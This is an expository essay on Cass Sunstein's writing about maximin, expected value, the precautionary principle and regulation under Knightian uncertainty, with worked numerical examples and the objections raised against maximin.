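# Cass Sunstein on Maximin, Expected Value and Catastrophic Risk

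## Risk, uncertainty and three ways to decide

Cass Sunstein is an American legal scholar who holds a university professorship at Harvard and writes about regulation and decision-making. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Legal Olympian*, he led the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs from 2009 to 2012, which reviews federal regulations and checks that their benefits generally exceed their costs.

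An official who compares costs with benefits needs to know how likely the benefits are. For some of the worst dangers governments consider, such as runaway climate change or a disaster from a new technology, it may be impossible to estimate this probability. Sunstein has written for about twenty years on what officials should do in such cases. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic dangers of unknown probability. The article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* followed in 2006, and the book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) applied the ideas to terrorism and climate change. He returned to the subject in the article *Maximin* (2020) and the book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). The latest of these works, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), adds artificial intelligence to the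 examples. Sunstein describes its closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

These works compare three decision rules. Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. Maximin ranks options only by their worst cases. Many governments and treaties have adopted some version of the third rule, the precautionary principle. How well each rule works depends on what the decision-maker knows.

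### From risk to ignorance

In this literature, "risk" refers only to situations where a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and put a probability on each. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. Under bounded uncertainty, which falls between the two, the decision-maker knows only that a probability lies in some range, such as 1% to 5%. Under ignorance, the decision-maker cannot even list the possible outcomes.

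In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty by asking whether anyone could group enough similar cases to measure a chance. He began with a perfect die, where arithmetic alone gives the probability of a six and throwing the die a few hundred thousand times would add nothing. Arithmetic can't show how many buildings in a region will burn, but statistics can, at least roughly. Nobody can say whether a particular building will catch fire, but an insurer that covers many buildings can convert the losses into a fixed cost. Champagne producers do the same with bottles that burst in the cellar. Since a nearly constant share bursts, they include the loss in the price, like the cost of labor.

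Knight contrasted these cases with that of a manufacturer deciding whether to make a large investment in a bigger factory. The manufacturer can make an estimate from the figures and will feel more or less confident in it. But there are too few similar decisions to count how often such estimates are wrong, so Knight thought it meaningless to speak of an objective probability of error. He reserved "risk" for measurable cases and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones.

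John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction with examples from public affairs. Roulette, wrote Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, is not uncertain in the relevant sense. Life expectancy is only slightly uncertain and the weather only moderately so. The prospect of a European war is uncertain, and so are the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. On such matters Keynes saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability: "We simply do not know." (Sunstein's 2024 essay dates this passage to 1921, the year of Knight's book, but it comes from an article of February 1937.)

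Both economists treated the distinction as a matter of degree. Keynes graded his examples by how uncertain they were, and Knight wrote of "all gradations" between a uniform group of insured lives and a wholly unique judgment, adding that the pure extremes probably never occur in practice. Any decision, even the manufacturer's, can be placed in a class of cases if the standard of similarity is loose enough. In Sunstein's example, officials who know only that a probability lies between 1.99% and 2% are close to a situation of risk, while officials who know only that it lies between 1% and 99% are close to pure Knightian uncertainty. Most cases of practical interest fall somewhere in between, and economists dispute whether pure uncertainty exists at all.

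Sunstein gives several reasons why probabilities may be missing. An event may be new or unrepeatable. It may arise from a system whose parts interact in ways nobody can predict, or from so many separate factors that any probability assigned to it would have no basis. Research closes some of these gaps over time, turning ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk, and that can be a reason to wait. Until 2023, the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis told agencies to consider deferring a decision when data were short, but warned that delay has costs. Officials who lack the data to judge the hazard will usually lack the data to judge those costs too.

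### Expected value

Keynes noticed, with some irony, that practical people act despite uncertainty as though they had a list of advantages and disadvantages, "each multiplied by its appropriate probability, waiting to be summed." That sum is the expected value of a choice. If the possible outcomes have values v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, and a person who follows the expected value rule picks the choice with the highest total.

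Sunstein explains the rule with three hazards:

| Hazard | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 million | 200 |
| Even chance of a disaster | 50% | 400 | 200 |
| Certain loss | 100% | 200 | 200 |

An official who goes by expected value treats all three alike. At $6 million for each death averted, it is worth spending up to $1.2 billion to remove any one of them. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Sunstein normally favors. One advantage is that it justifies spending a definite amount on the remote catastrophe, whereas an official going by instinct might ignore a one-in-a-million danger or think of nothing else. A plain count of expected deaths leaves out the question of whether suddenly losing 200 million people would be worse than a million separate losses of 200.

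The method is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. Suppose scientists could say only that the probability of the first hazard lies between one in ten million and one in 100,000. Expected deaths would then lie between 20 and 2,000, and the value of removing the hazard between $120 million and $12 billion. A $50 million precaution would be justified at both ends of that range and a $20 billion precaution at neither, so the method can still give an answer when the probability is known only within bounds. But a $1 billion precaution would be justified at the high end and not at the low end, so the range would not settle whether to take it. If the scientists could give no range at all, expected value could not be calculated.

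### Maximin

Maximin, short for "maximizing the minimum," is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying it requires only a ranking of the options' worst outcomes, not their probabilities or any information about other possible outcomes.

When probabilities are available, maximin ignores most of what the decision-maker knows, and Sunstein calls the rule foolish in that setting. He offers a choice between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of winning or losing $5. The second gives a 99.9% chance of winning $2,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $6. A follower of maximin must take the first because its worst outcome is $1 better, even though its expected value is zero and the second's is about $1,998. If the possible loss in the second gamble fell from $6 to $4, the same person would switch, although the change adds only a fifth of a cent to the gamble's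 expected value.

Sunstein wrote in 2020 that maximin as a general rule is "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to make people worse off. The rule has had no formal role in American regulation, but he expected that officials who cannot carry out a normal cost-benefit analysis might be drawn to it, especially for climate change and new technologies.

Missing probabilities are not enough to justify maximin. If the probabilities are removed from the two gambles, the person choosing knows only that one ends in a gain or loss of $5 and the other in a gain of $2,000 or a loss of $6. Maximin still favors the first, and most people would still think that a mistake, since it gives up a chance at $2,000 to guard against one extra dollar of loss. In 2005 Sunstein came near to saying that maximin fails under risk and succeeds under uncertainty, when he called it an appealing rule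 whenever uncertainty is present, particularly for extremely bad outcomes. In his later work he accepts it only on further conditions, which concern how bad the worst case is and how much must be given up to avoid it.

### The precautionary principle

In public debate, the usual alternative to cost-benefit analysis is the precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, doubt about a harm is no reason to delay action. The standard example is the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein does not object to this form. People buy smoke detectors and wear seatbelts without proof that they will need them, and the words "cost-effective" already allow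 for weighing costs against benefits.

The strong form requires action against a possible harm even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. According to the 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature, activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein reads the strong form charitably, as requiring some scientific plausibility before a danger counts, but the bar is very low. Unlike the Rio text, the strong form does not require the danger to be serious or irreversible.

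Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. This differs from the common complaint that it is too expensive. Regulation creates risks of its own, and these also meet the principle's low threshold for precaution. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but also keeps useful drugs from patients who may die without them. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid an accident will probably burn more coal, which worsens air pollution and global warming. Blocking genetically modified crops may prevent ecological damage but may also deny cheaper and healthier food to people in poor countries.

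His figures for arsenic in drinking water illustrate this. On a worst-case view, the existing American limit of 50 parts per billion might have caused more than 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would push some households onto private wells, which contain more arsenic. Expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ran from $7 million to $50 million, with one of the most careful studies at $15 million. Sunstein did not endorse any of these, but at the lowest estimate, spending $200 million might cause as many as 30 deaths. Someone who must avoid every possible harm can therefore neither keep the old limit nor adopt the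 new one. Cost-benefit analysis can at least give an answer. With each life valued at $6 million and the side effects left out, the stricter limit is worth having if it can be expected to save more than about 33 people a year.

Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find the strong principle useful, even if it forbids everything. It seems to give guidance because people see only some of the dangers. They feel a loss more keenly than a forgone gain of the same size, so the harm from a new drug weighs more with them than the harm from its absence. They tend to assume that nature is benign. Vivid dangers distract them from dull ones, and when an outcome frightens them, they may stop asking how likely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, for example, some residents took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably increased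 their overall risk.

Defenders of the principle reply that governments are short-sighted and people are often too optimistic, so favoring health and the environment may correct an opposite bias. Sunstein grants that this is sometimes true, but points out that in a case like nuclear power there are environmental reasons on both sides, and that the people who would gain from genetically modified food may be as poorly represented in politics as the environment is. Defenders could also limit the principle to grave dangers. This would avoid the paralysis in many cases, because the side effects of a precaution are often much smaller than the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. But it would require comparing the dangers on each side, which the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary. Sunstein welcomes this change and developed his own narrower principle for catastrophes from it.

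Sunstein also uses the point that every option has its dangers to defend maximin against a famous piece of ridicule. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi, criticizing the philosopher John Rawls for basing a theory of justice on maximin, argued that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Sunstein answers that Harsanyi considered only one of the two options. Never crossing the street also has a worst case, which may be just as bad, since a person could miss a doctor's appointment or die in an accident at home. Maximin requires people to compare the worst outcomes of their options, not to avoid every action that could end badly, so unlike the strong precautionary principle it can never rule out all of them.

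The reply removes the absurdity, but if death is the worst case whether the pedestrian crosses or stays put, maximin produces a tie, and the pedestrian needs some other reason to cross. People ordinarily have one, because they know roughly how rarely careful pedestrians come to harm. Crossing a street is therefore a case of risk, for which Sunstein would not recommend maximin.

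## When Sunstein accepts maximin

Sunstein's replacement for the strong precautionary principle, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, covers only possible catastrophes. He set out three versions that differ in strength in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* and a short companion paper, both from 2006.

Under the mildest form of the principle, officials should count a catastrophe at its full expected value, however unlikely it is. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already requires this, but governments often fail to do it. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) blames psychology and politics. People do not always appreciate how large the expected value of a catastrophic loss can be. Politicians may put off precautions without good reason, because the costs are immediate and the benefits may not arrive until the distant future.

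A stronger form adds a premium for the secondary damage that a catastrophe would cause. A disaster that killed 200 million people would also ruin businesses, hospitals and governments that the survivors relied on. If this damage doubled the total loss, removing a one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster would be worth up to $2.4 billion, rather than $1.2 billion.

Officials need a probability to apply either of these forms. The strongest form, which applies maximin, is for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

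### Four situations where maximin is attractive

In the 2020 article in which he dismissed maximin as a general rule, Sunstein also described four situations where the rule is attractive:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that its expected cost is still large.
- The probability distribution has a "fat tail" of extremely bad outcomes.
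- Officials face Knightian uncertainty.

Only the last of these requires that the probabilities be unknown. When the worst case is fairly likely, or when its expected cost is large despite a tiny probability, cost-benefit analysis may favor removing the danger. Maximin then leads to the same decision, but officials don't need it.

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast damages rise as outcomes become more extreme. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, which has an expected cost of $100 million. If each tenfold increase in the loss is a hundred times less likely, a $10 billion loss adds only $10 million to the expected cost and a $100 billion loss only $1 million. But if the tail is fat, and each tenfold increase is only five times less likely, the same two losses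 add $200 million and $400 million, and still larger losses add even more. Most of the expected cost then comes from the extremes, and an official who plans for a typical bad outcome will spend far too little.

Sunstein describes fat tails as cases where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. This is stricter than the usual meaning, which allows larger losses to be less likely, as they are in the example above. He adds that fat tails and Knightian uncertainty may occur together, as they would if scientists knew that extreme outcomes were a serious possibility but could not work out how quickly their probability falls. For both situations, he warns that maximin becomes hard to defend when removing the danger is very expensive or means giving up very large gains.

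### What officials should try first

Even under Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein does not immediately turn to maximin. Officials can sometimes wait until they know more, although waiting can be deadly, as in the coronavirus pandemic.

Officials can also try breakeven analysis to work out how likely or how large a benefit would have to be to justify a measure's cost. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 1%, the breakeven probability. Officials who know only that the probability is between 2% and 5% can therefore go ahead. Sunstein (2015) recommended the method to financial regulators, while admitting that it falls short of full cost-benefit analysis because important figures are missing.

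The method works best when uncertainty is narrowly bounded. In one of Sunstein's examples from 2024, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which figure in that range is most likely, but the rule is worth having at any of them. In another, a new technology has costs of $500 million and benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, so a ban would be a mistake.

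Sunstein chose these numbers so that the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Breakeven analysis stops working when the ranges overlap widely. If a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, with no probabilities for either, officials can still calculate a breakeven probability for a particular loss, but they cannot tell whether the real probability is above or below it.

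Sunstein rejects the Principle of Insufficient Reason, which treats all outcomes as equally likely when their probabilities are unknown. Surveys suggest that people do reason this way, but he considers it arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no more reason to think them equal than unequal. The result also depends on how the outcomes are listed. If the list is "disaster" and "no disaster", disaster gets a probability of 50%. Dividing "no disaster" into large, moderate and small benefits lowers that probability to 25%, although nobody has learned anything about the danger.

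### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

For cases where these methods fail, Sunstein starts from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they would use maximin, but he did not recommend the rule for most decisions. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and named three conditions that make it plausible:

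- The person choosing cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The person cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. Someone in that position has much to lose by gambling and almost nothing to gain. Sunstein agrees that maximin seems quite rational in such cases.

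The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle in the essay *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which Sunstein quotes at length. In Gardiner's opening example, a person must choose between two options. Option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Maximin favors B because its worst outcome is much better than A's. Sunstein points out that A might be the better choice if it were almost certain to pay $100 and B were almost certain to end in a slap. When the probabilities are unknown, though, few people would risk being shot for an extra $50.

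Gardiner thought that climate change met all three conditions. The climate system is so complex that nobody has reliable probabilities for the size, distribution and timing of the damage. The damage might be catastrophic. The cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, seemed manageable for the world economy, especially compared with what climate change might cost.

These conditions also help answer the complaint that a precautionary principle could block any activity because of any fear. Gardiner presents them as limits on when the principle applies, and in his 2006 essay, he also requires threats to be realistic. Hopster notes that other writers on precaution have similar requirements under different names, such as Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement." Sunstein finds Gardiner's requirement puzzling, because people who dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must already know something about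 its probability. He suggests that Gardiner must have in mind cases where people know that an outcome's probability is trivial, even if they can't estimate the probabilities of the remaining outcomes.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the claim that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and offers a handful of practices from navigation as a better match. It also argues that ranking precautionary principles by strength makes little sense, because precautionary practices are too varied for a single scale. If the paper is right, Gardiner has not found the core of precaution, but maximin may still be reasonable in cases that meet Rawls's conditions.

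### The triviality objection

Hardly anyone will object to a precaution if people care very little about what they give up by taking it. Sunstein gives the example of paying $1 to remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability, which people should obviously do. He also imagines two policies that would both, at best, give everyone a wonderful life. At worst, the first would leave two people with lives that are only nearly wonderful, while the second would leave everyone with a horrible life. People can see that the first policy is better without a theory of rational choice.

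The political theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument in 1983 for applying maximin to nuclear power when the alternatives have the same best outcome. Sunstein accepts the reasoning but thinks that nuclear power and the genetically modified crops that Gardiner also used now look like badly dated examples of it.

Real disputes are seldom this easy, because removing a catastrophic danger usually causes large losses. Here Sunstein disagrees with Gardiner about climate change. A country that did everything it could to avoid the worst case would have to cut emissions very quickly, and Sunstein expects this would raise energy prices and cause unemployment and poverty. He finds it implausible that a government could care "very little, if anything" about such losses. Each further precaution may also cost more, or achieve less, than the one before. Applying maximin strictly to pandemics might keep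 people at home indefinitely. Sunstein accepts that this could be right, but he does not think officials can justify it by the worst case alone, without trying to learn more about the probabilities.

Gardiner and Sunstein are closer than they appear. Gardiner defended the cost of stabilizing emissions partly by comparing it with the possible damage from climate change. This is a weaker requirement than Rawls's, which is that people care little about the gains, since a cost can be small relative to a catastrophe and still matter a great deal. Sunstein makes the comparison explicit. He argues that Rawls's requirement is too strict and must be dropped if maximin is to be useful in real cases.

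### Two questions in place of Rawls's condition

Sunstein replaces the requirement with two questions he credits to Elster: how bad is the worst case compared with the other bad outcomes, and what do people lose by choosing maximin? He thinks officials can often answer both, at least roughly, even when they cannot assign any probabilities.

His first illustration has two options with unknown probabilities:

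| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | −5 |
| Second option | 15 | −6 |

Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is −5, which is better than −6. Whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for. People have little reason to follow maximin if 15 is much better than 10 and they hardly care about the difference between −5 and −6. Maximin is much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death.

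Suppose that the bad outcome is equally likely under both options. Compared with the first option, the second gains 5 points if things go well and loses 1 point if they go badly. Taken at face value, these numbers give the first option the higher expected value only if the probability of the bad outcome is above five in six, or about 83%. If the extra loss is instead a death, and people would count it as 100 points rather than 1, the breakeven probability falls to 5 in 105, or slightly under 5%. Caution is therefore easier to defend in the second case, even for someone who knows nothing about the real probability.

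Sunstein's regulatory example counts against maximin. Compared with a ban, a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires a ban because losing nothing is better than losing $10 million. But the country would give up a possible $2 billion a year to avoid a loss it could easily absorb. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the ban would have the higher expected value only when the probability of the loss was above 99.5%.

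Sunstein says that officials might favor maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, in cases like this. He does not defend maximax in general either, but would use it when the options have roughly equal worst cases and one has a far better best case. The triviality objection also applies here, since few people would turn down a much larger possible gain at almost no extra risk.

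Sunstein describes the whole procedure as a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin. Officials do not need probabilities for it, but they do need a cardinal ranking, which means judging how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as which is worse. Sunstein thinks they can usually do this in regulation. He admits that they may not be able to when the losses are hard to compare, as with the deaths from a pandemic and the harm from enormous spending to control it.

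In Sunstein's final version of the rule, maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options' potential gains do not differ hugely, and following maximin does not itself lead to very large losses. He gives no numbers for "much worse" or "very large."

### Lost miracles and too many hazards

Maximin takes no account of best cases. In the 2020 article, Sunstein warns about technologies that offer "miracles," meaning extremely large benefits whose probability is low or unknown. He regards them as a possible mirror image of worst cases. An unknown chance of a miracle can count against a precaution if an unknown chance of catastrophe can justify one.

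In 2024, Sunstein cited Rowell's *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020) on this point. Rowell compares catastrophes, which make people poorer and sicker, with "wonders," which make them wealthier and healthier. She links the unequal treatment of the two to loss aversion. Taking miracles seriously makes maximin harder to apply to new technologies, because a ban that removes the worst case may also remove the best case.

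The other limit arises when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many other hazards with known probabilities from 1% to 90%. The outcomes of these other hazards range from bad to extremely bad, but none would be catastrophic. The society can remove any of these dangers, but only at a high price. If it follows maximin, it will start with the uncertain catastrophes, and paying to remove even one might leave no money to prevent an extremely bad outcome that is 90% likely. Following the rule could make the society poor and miserable.

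This argument is strongest against officials who consider one danger at a time, as regulators usually do. If a government applied maximin to its whole budget, preventing one catastrophe would leave the others possible, so the worst case might be hardly any better. The government would also have to count extreme poverty among the possible outcomes. But maximin would still give the government no reason to prefer removing a 90% danger over a remote one if the remote danger was worse.

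Sunstein finds indirect support for a more moderate approach in research on how people think society should distribute goods. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer reported in 1992 that most people reject both maximizing the average and Rawls's principle of allowing inequality only if it helps the worst off. Most prefer to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum. Sunstein suggests that a sensible society would similarly guard against especially bad outcomes without always choosing the option with the least bad worst case. This evidence only weakly supports a rule about uncertainty, because it concerns the distribution of goods. Sunstein also cautions in the same essay that people's intuitions may reveal little about what rationality requires.

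### How the emphasis changed

Sunstein has never defended maximin as a general rule. Even *Laws of Fear*, where he was most favorable to it, recommended it only for uncertainty. The amount of attention he paid to the downsides of following it changed over the years.

In 2006 Sunstein was mainly worried that governments would neglect catastrophes. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a year later, warned against both neglect and overreaction. He stressed that people need to know what they will lose from precautions as well as from inaction. According to a review in City Journal, he rejected the "1 percent doctrine" associated with US Vice President Dick Cheney, under which a government should treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty. Applied strictly, the doctrine might require the United States to close its borders in case a cargo ship was carrying a nuclear weapon, which could cause thousands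 of deaths by increasing world poverty. The reviewer found that Sunstein accepted action against a worst case only in "a few situations," mainly where nobody can know the probability, and only if people keep in mind that the action might make things worse. For bounded uncertainty, the book offers an alternative to maximin, in which planners should list a wide range of scenarios and look for policies that do well in most or all of them.

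By 2020 Sunstein found maximin appealing only in the four situations, and he warned that using it could mean losing miracles. *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) applied the same ideas to COVID-19 as well as climate change. According to Harvard Law School's summary of the book, Sunstein argues that maximin "may be necessary" when officials lack important information and the worst case is "too disastrous to contemplate."

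The political scientist Leigh Raymond complained in a review that the book leaves its policy implications unclear. The criticism is fair of the later essay too. An official may agree that maximin is reasonable when the worst case is bad enough and the precaution costs little enough, and still not know whether a particular precaution qualifies. Sunstein partly accepts this, writing in 2024 that no simple rule is defensible in the hardest cases and that officials must make judgments that decision theory cannot provide.

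The 2024 essay spends several pages on the costs of maximin but concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Sunstein accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions: "well, so be it." He sets no limit here on what the measures may cost. In the three-part rule he had stated shortly before, the absence of very large losses was part of the case for maximin, although he allowed that maximin might also be reasonable in some cases that do not fit that description.

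## Objections to the rule and Sunstein's replies

In his 2024 essay, Sunstein answers four objections to using maximin under uncertainty and ranks them from weakest to strongest, starting with the triviality objection. The other three are about probability: that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, that Knightian uncertainty does not exist, and that it is too rare to matter.

### Infinite risk aversion

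Kenneth Arrow, Richard Musgrave, Harsanyi and other economists made this objection to Rawls in the 1970s. Harsanyi also supplied the street-crossing example. Musgrave argued that even when the stakes are high, people may accept a lower guaranteed minimum in return for a chance of larger gains. They would always choose maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk.

Suppose someone can have $100 for certain or an even chance of $90 or $1,000. Maximin selects the certain $100. Economists represent risk aversion with a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If x dollars have a utility of −1/xᵏ, a larger k means stronger risk aversion, and a person will prefer the certain $100 only if k is above about 6.6. If the smaller prize rises from $90 to $99, k must be above about 69, and at $99.99 it must be over 6,900. Maximin selects the certain $100 whenever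 the smaller prize is below $100, so no finite k can match it in every case.

Sunstein replies that people can be averse to a risk only when they have some idea of the odds. Under Knightian uncertainty they have none, so choosing the safer option does not reveal infinite risk aversion. He concedes that a version of the objection could work under bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the probability of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, unqualified maximin would still require them to eliminate the risk, whatever the cost.

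This reply shows that "risk aversion" is the wrong name for the problem, but it doesn't solve it. Even when nobody knows the probabilities, unqualified maximin sets no limit on what people should give up for a slightly better worst case, as in Sunstein's own choice between two gambles.

In 1993, the economist David Kelsey defended maximin by arguing that if people can only rank outcomes as better or worse, it is meaningless to call one sacrifice large and another improvement small. Sunstein cannot use this defense, because he thinks regulators often know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, and his own test for maximin depends on that knowledge. The objection therefore succeeds against maximin as a general rule, but not against Sunstein's qualified version, which limits the sacrifice.

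### Whether uncertainty exists

Milton Friedman wrote in 1976 that economists may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. He was following Leonard Savage, who treated probability as a personal degree of belief. Choices can reveal such beliefs. If someone will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, that person's probability of rain is about 30%. On this view, everyone who makes decisions always has probabilities, so an official can always calculate expected value.

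Sunstein agrees that choices, including those of regulators, reveal subjective probabilities. But he points out that his two Labrador retrievers' choices also reveal them when the dogs decide how to react to cars, strangers and mysterious noises. Both dogs and people can still face objective uncertainty. He borrows an example from Elster, who observed that a political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy rather than a dictatorship in the year 3000. Elster doubted that anyone would even consider acting on the number.

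Sunstein also imagines an urn containing 250 balls. Drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one costs $1,000, but the owner will not say how many of each there are. Someone who agrees to draw may be acting as if at least half the balls are blue, but that decision is not evidence of what the urn contains.

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence arrives, can accept all this. The person at the urn must still draw or decline, and needs some view of how likely blue is to choose sensibly. Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction*, describes a regulatory case with the same difficulty, which the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule had analyzed. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether the flat-tailed horned lizard was threatened, although the only method of estimating its numbers had proved unreliable. The agency had to act as if the lizard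 was either scarce, by listing it, or common, by not listing it. A court rejected as arbitrary the agency's decision not to list the lizard. Vermeule thought that listing it would have been equally arbitrary, and that courts should let agencies pick when they must choose without the necessary information.

Sunstein's examples show that a probability inferred from a choice may have no evidence behind it, but not that officials can act without giving some outcomes more weight than others. Maximin itself puts all the weight on the worst case, and that weighting needs justification as much as any other.

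### What experiments and surveys can show

Friedman's claim about how people behave can be tested. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed an experiment with two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when a black ball wins $10, and also when a red ball does. If their choices revealed probabilities, they would have to believe that black and red each make up less than half of the second urn, which is impossible. Ellsberg reported that some people, including Savage, kept to their choices after he explained the problem.

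Economists call this behavior ambiguity aversion. The psychological evidence for it is weaker than Ellsberg's example suggests, so it offers less support for caution about unknown dangers than it might seem to. According to Weisbach, a review by Stefan Trautmann found that when the same people faced two versions of the experiment, only about 12% were ambiguity averse in both, while more than 60% chose almost at random. People also showed no aversion to unknown odds, and sometimes preferred them, when the event was unlikely or the outcome was a loss, and both conditions hold for an improbable catastrophe.

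Sunstein surveyed law students for his 2006 work on catastrophes. Only 22% gave priority to a one-in-a-million catastrophe. In one choice under uncertainty, 85.5% rejected maximin.

The first result concerns a known probability, so it cannot show what the students thought of maximin under uncertainty, though it fits Sunstein's worry that people neglect remote catastrophes. The second is evidence against the idea that people automatically use maximin when probabilities are missing. But it comes from a single choice, and Sunstein would also reject maximin if the worst cases were similar and one option offered much larger gains. Law students answering a hypothetical question are also a poor sample of the public, and of officials who will be held accountable for a disaster. A larger and more varied sample would give a better estimate of what people prefer, but could not establish that their preferences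 are right.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Economists have developed rules for people who can narrow a probability to a range but not to a single figure. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known one in 1989. Their rule is to calculate the expected value of each option at every probability in the range, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Weisbach illustrates it with a coin whose probability of heads is between 40% and 60%. One bet costs $50 and pays $110 for heads, and another costs the same and pays $110 for tails. Each bet has a lowest expected value of 0.4 × $110 − $50 = −$6, so someone following the rule would decline both.

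This is less extreme than plain maximin, which depends only on the possible loss of $50. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, the lowest expected value would also be −$50, and the two rules would give the same result. Plain maximin is therefore the limiting case in which people know nothing about the probabilities.

The rule also offers a way to avoid the difficulty Sunstein conceded. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and its probability is between 0.02% and 0.05%. Officials who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler would be cautious and use the upper figure, but they would still pay no more than $50 million to remove the danger.

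The rule can work badly when people make decisions one at a time. Someone who took both bets on the coin would pay $100 and receive $110 whichever way it landed, a certain gain of $10. A follower of the rule would accept the two bets if they were offered together but reject each one if it were offered alone, and so miss out on the $10. A government that considers each hazard separately could make the same mistake.

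The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity aversion is irrational because it conflicts with the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and attempts to fix this can lead to an aversion to new information. Al-Najjar later added that even if people are averse to ambiguity, government agencies should not imitate them, just as an expert should not copy a client's mistakes.

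He also argued that a Bayesian could prefer Ellsberg's first urn. Suppose people imagine drawing twice, with the first ball put back before the second draw. The known urn gives a 25% chance of two reds, 25% of two blacks and 50% of one of each. If every mixture in the unknown urn is equally likely, each of these results has a probability of about one-third. Someone who bets on red both times wins once on average with either urn, but the unknown urn is more likely to produce two wins or none. An ordinary dislike of risk is then enough to explain the preference. But this explanation assumes that every mixture is equally likely, which is the kind of assumption Sunstein rejects as arbitrary.

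### Breakeven probabilities

Sunstein largely accepts the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators of food, workplaces and air pollution deal with hazards that recur often enough to measure their frequency. In harder cases, they may still be able to state a range or assign probabilities to different probability estimates. His remaining defense is that "exotic cases do arise" and that people are living with some of them now.

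If most uncertainty is bounded, officials can usually rely on breakeven analysis, which comes down to a short formula. If a precaution costs C and removes a probability p of losing L, it is worth its cost when the expected loss, p × L, is greater than C, or equivalently when

p > C/L.

A precaution that costs 1 and removes a possible loss of 1,000 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. If the precaution removes only half the danger, the probability must be above 0.2%. The cost has to include any benefits that people give up, so for a ban on a promising technology it may be much larger than the cost of enforcement.

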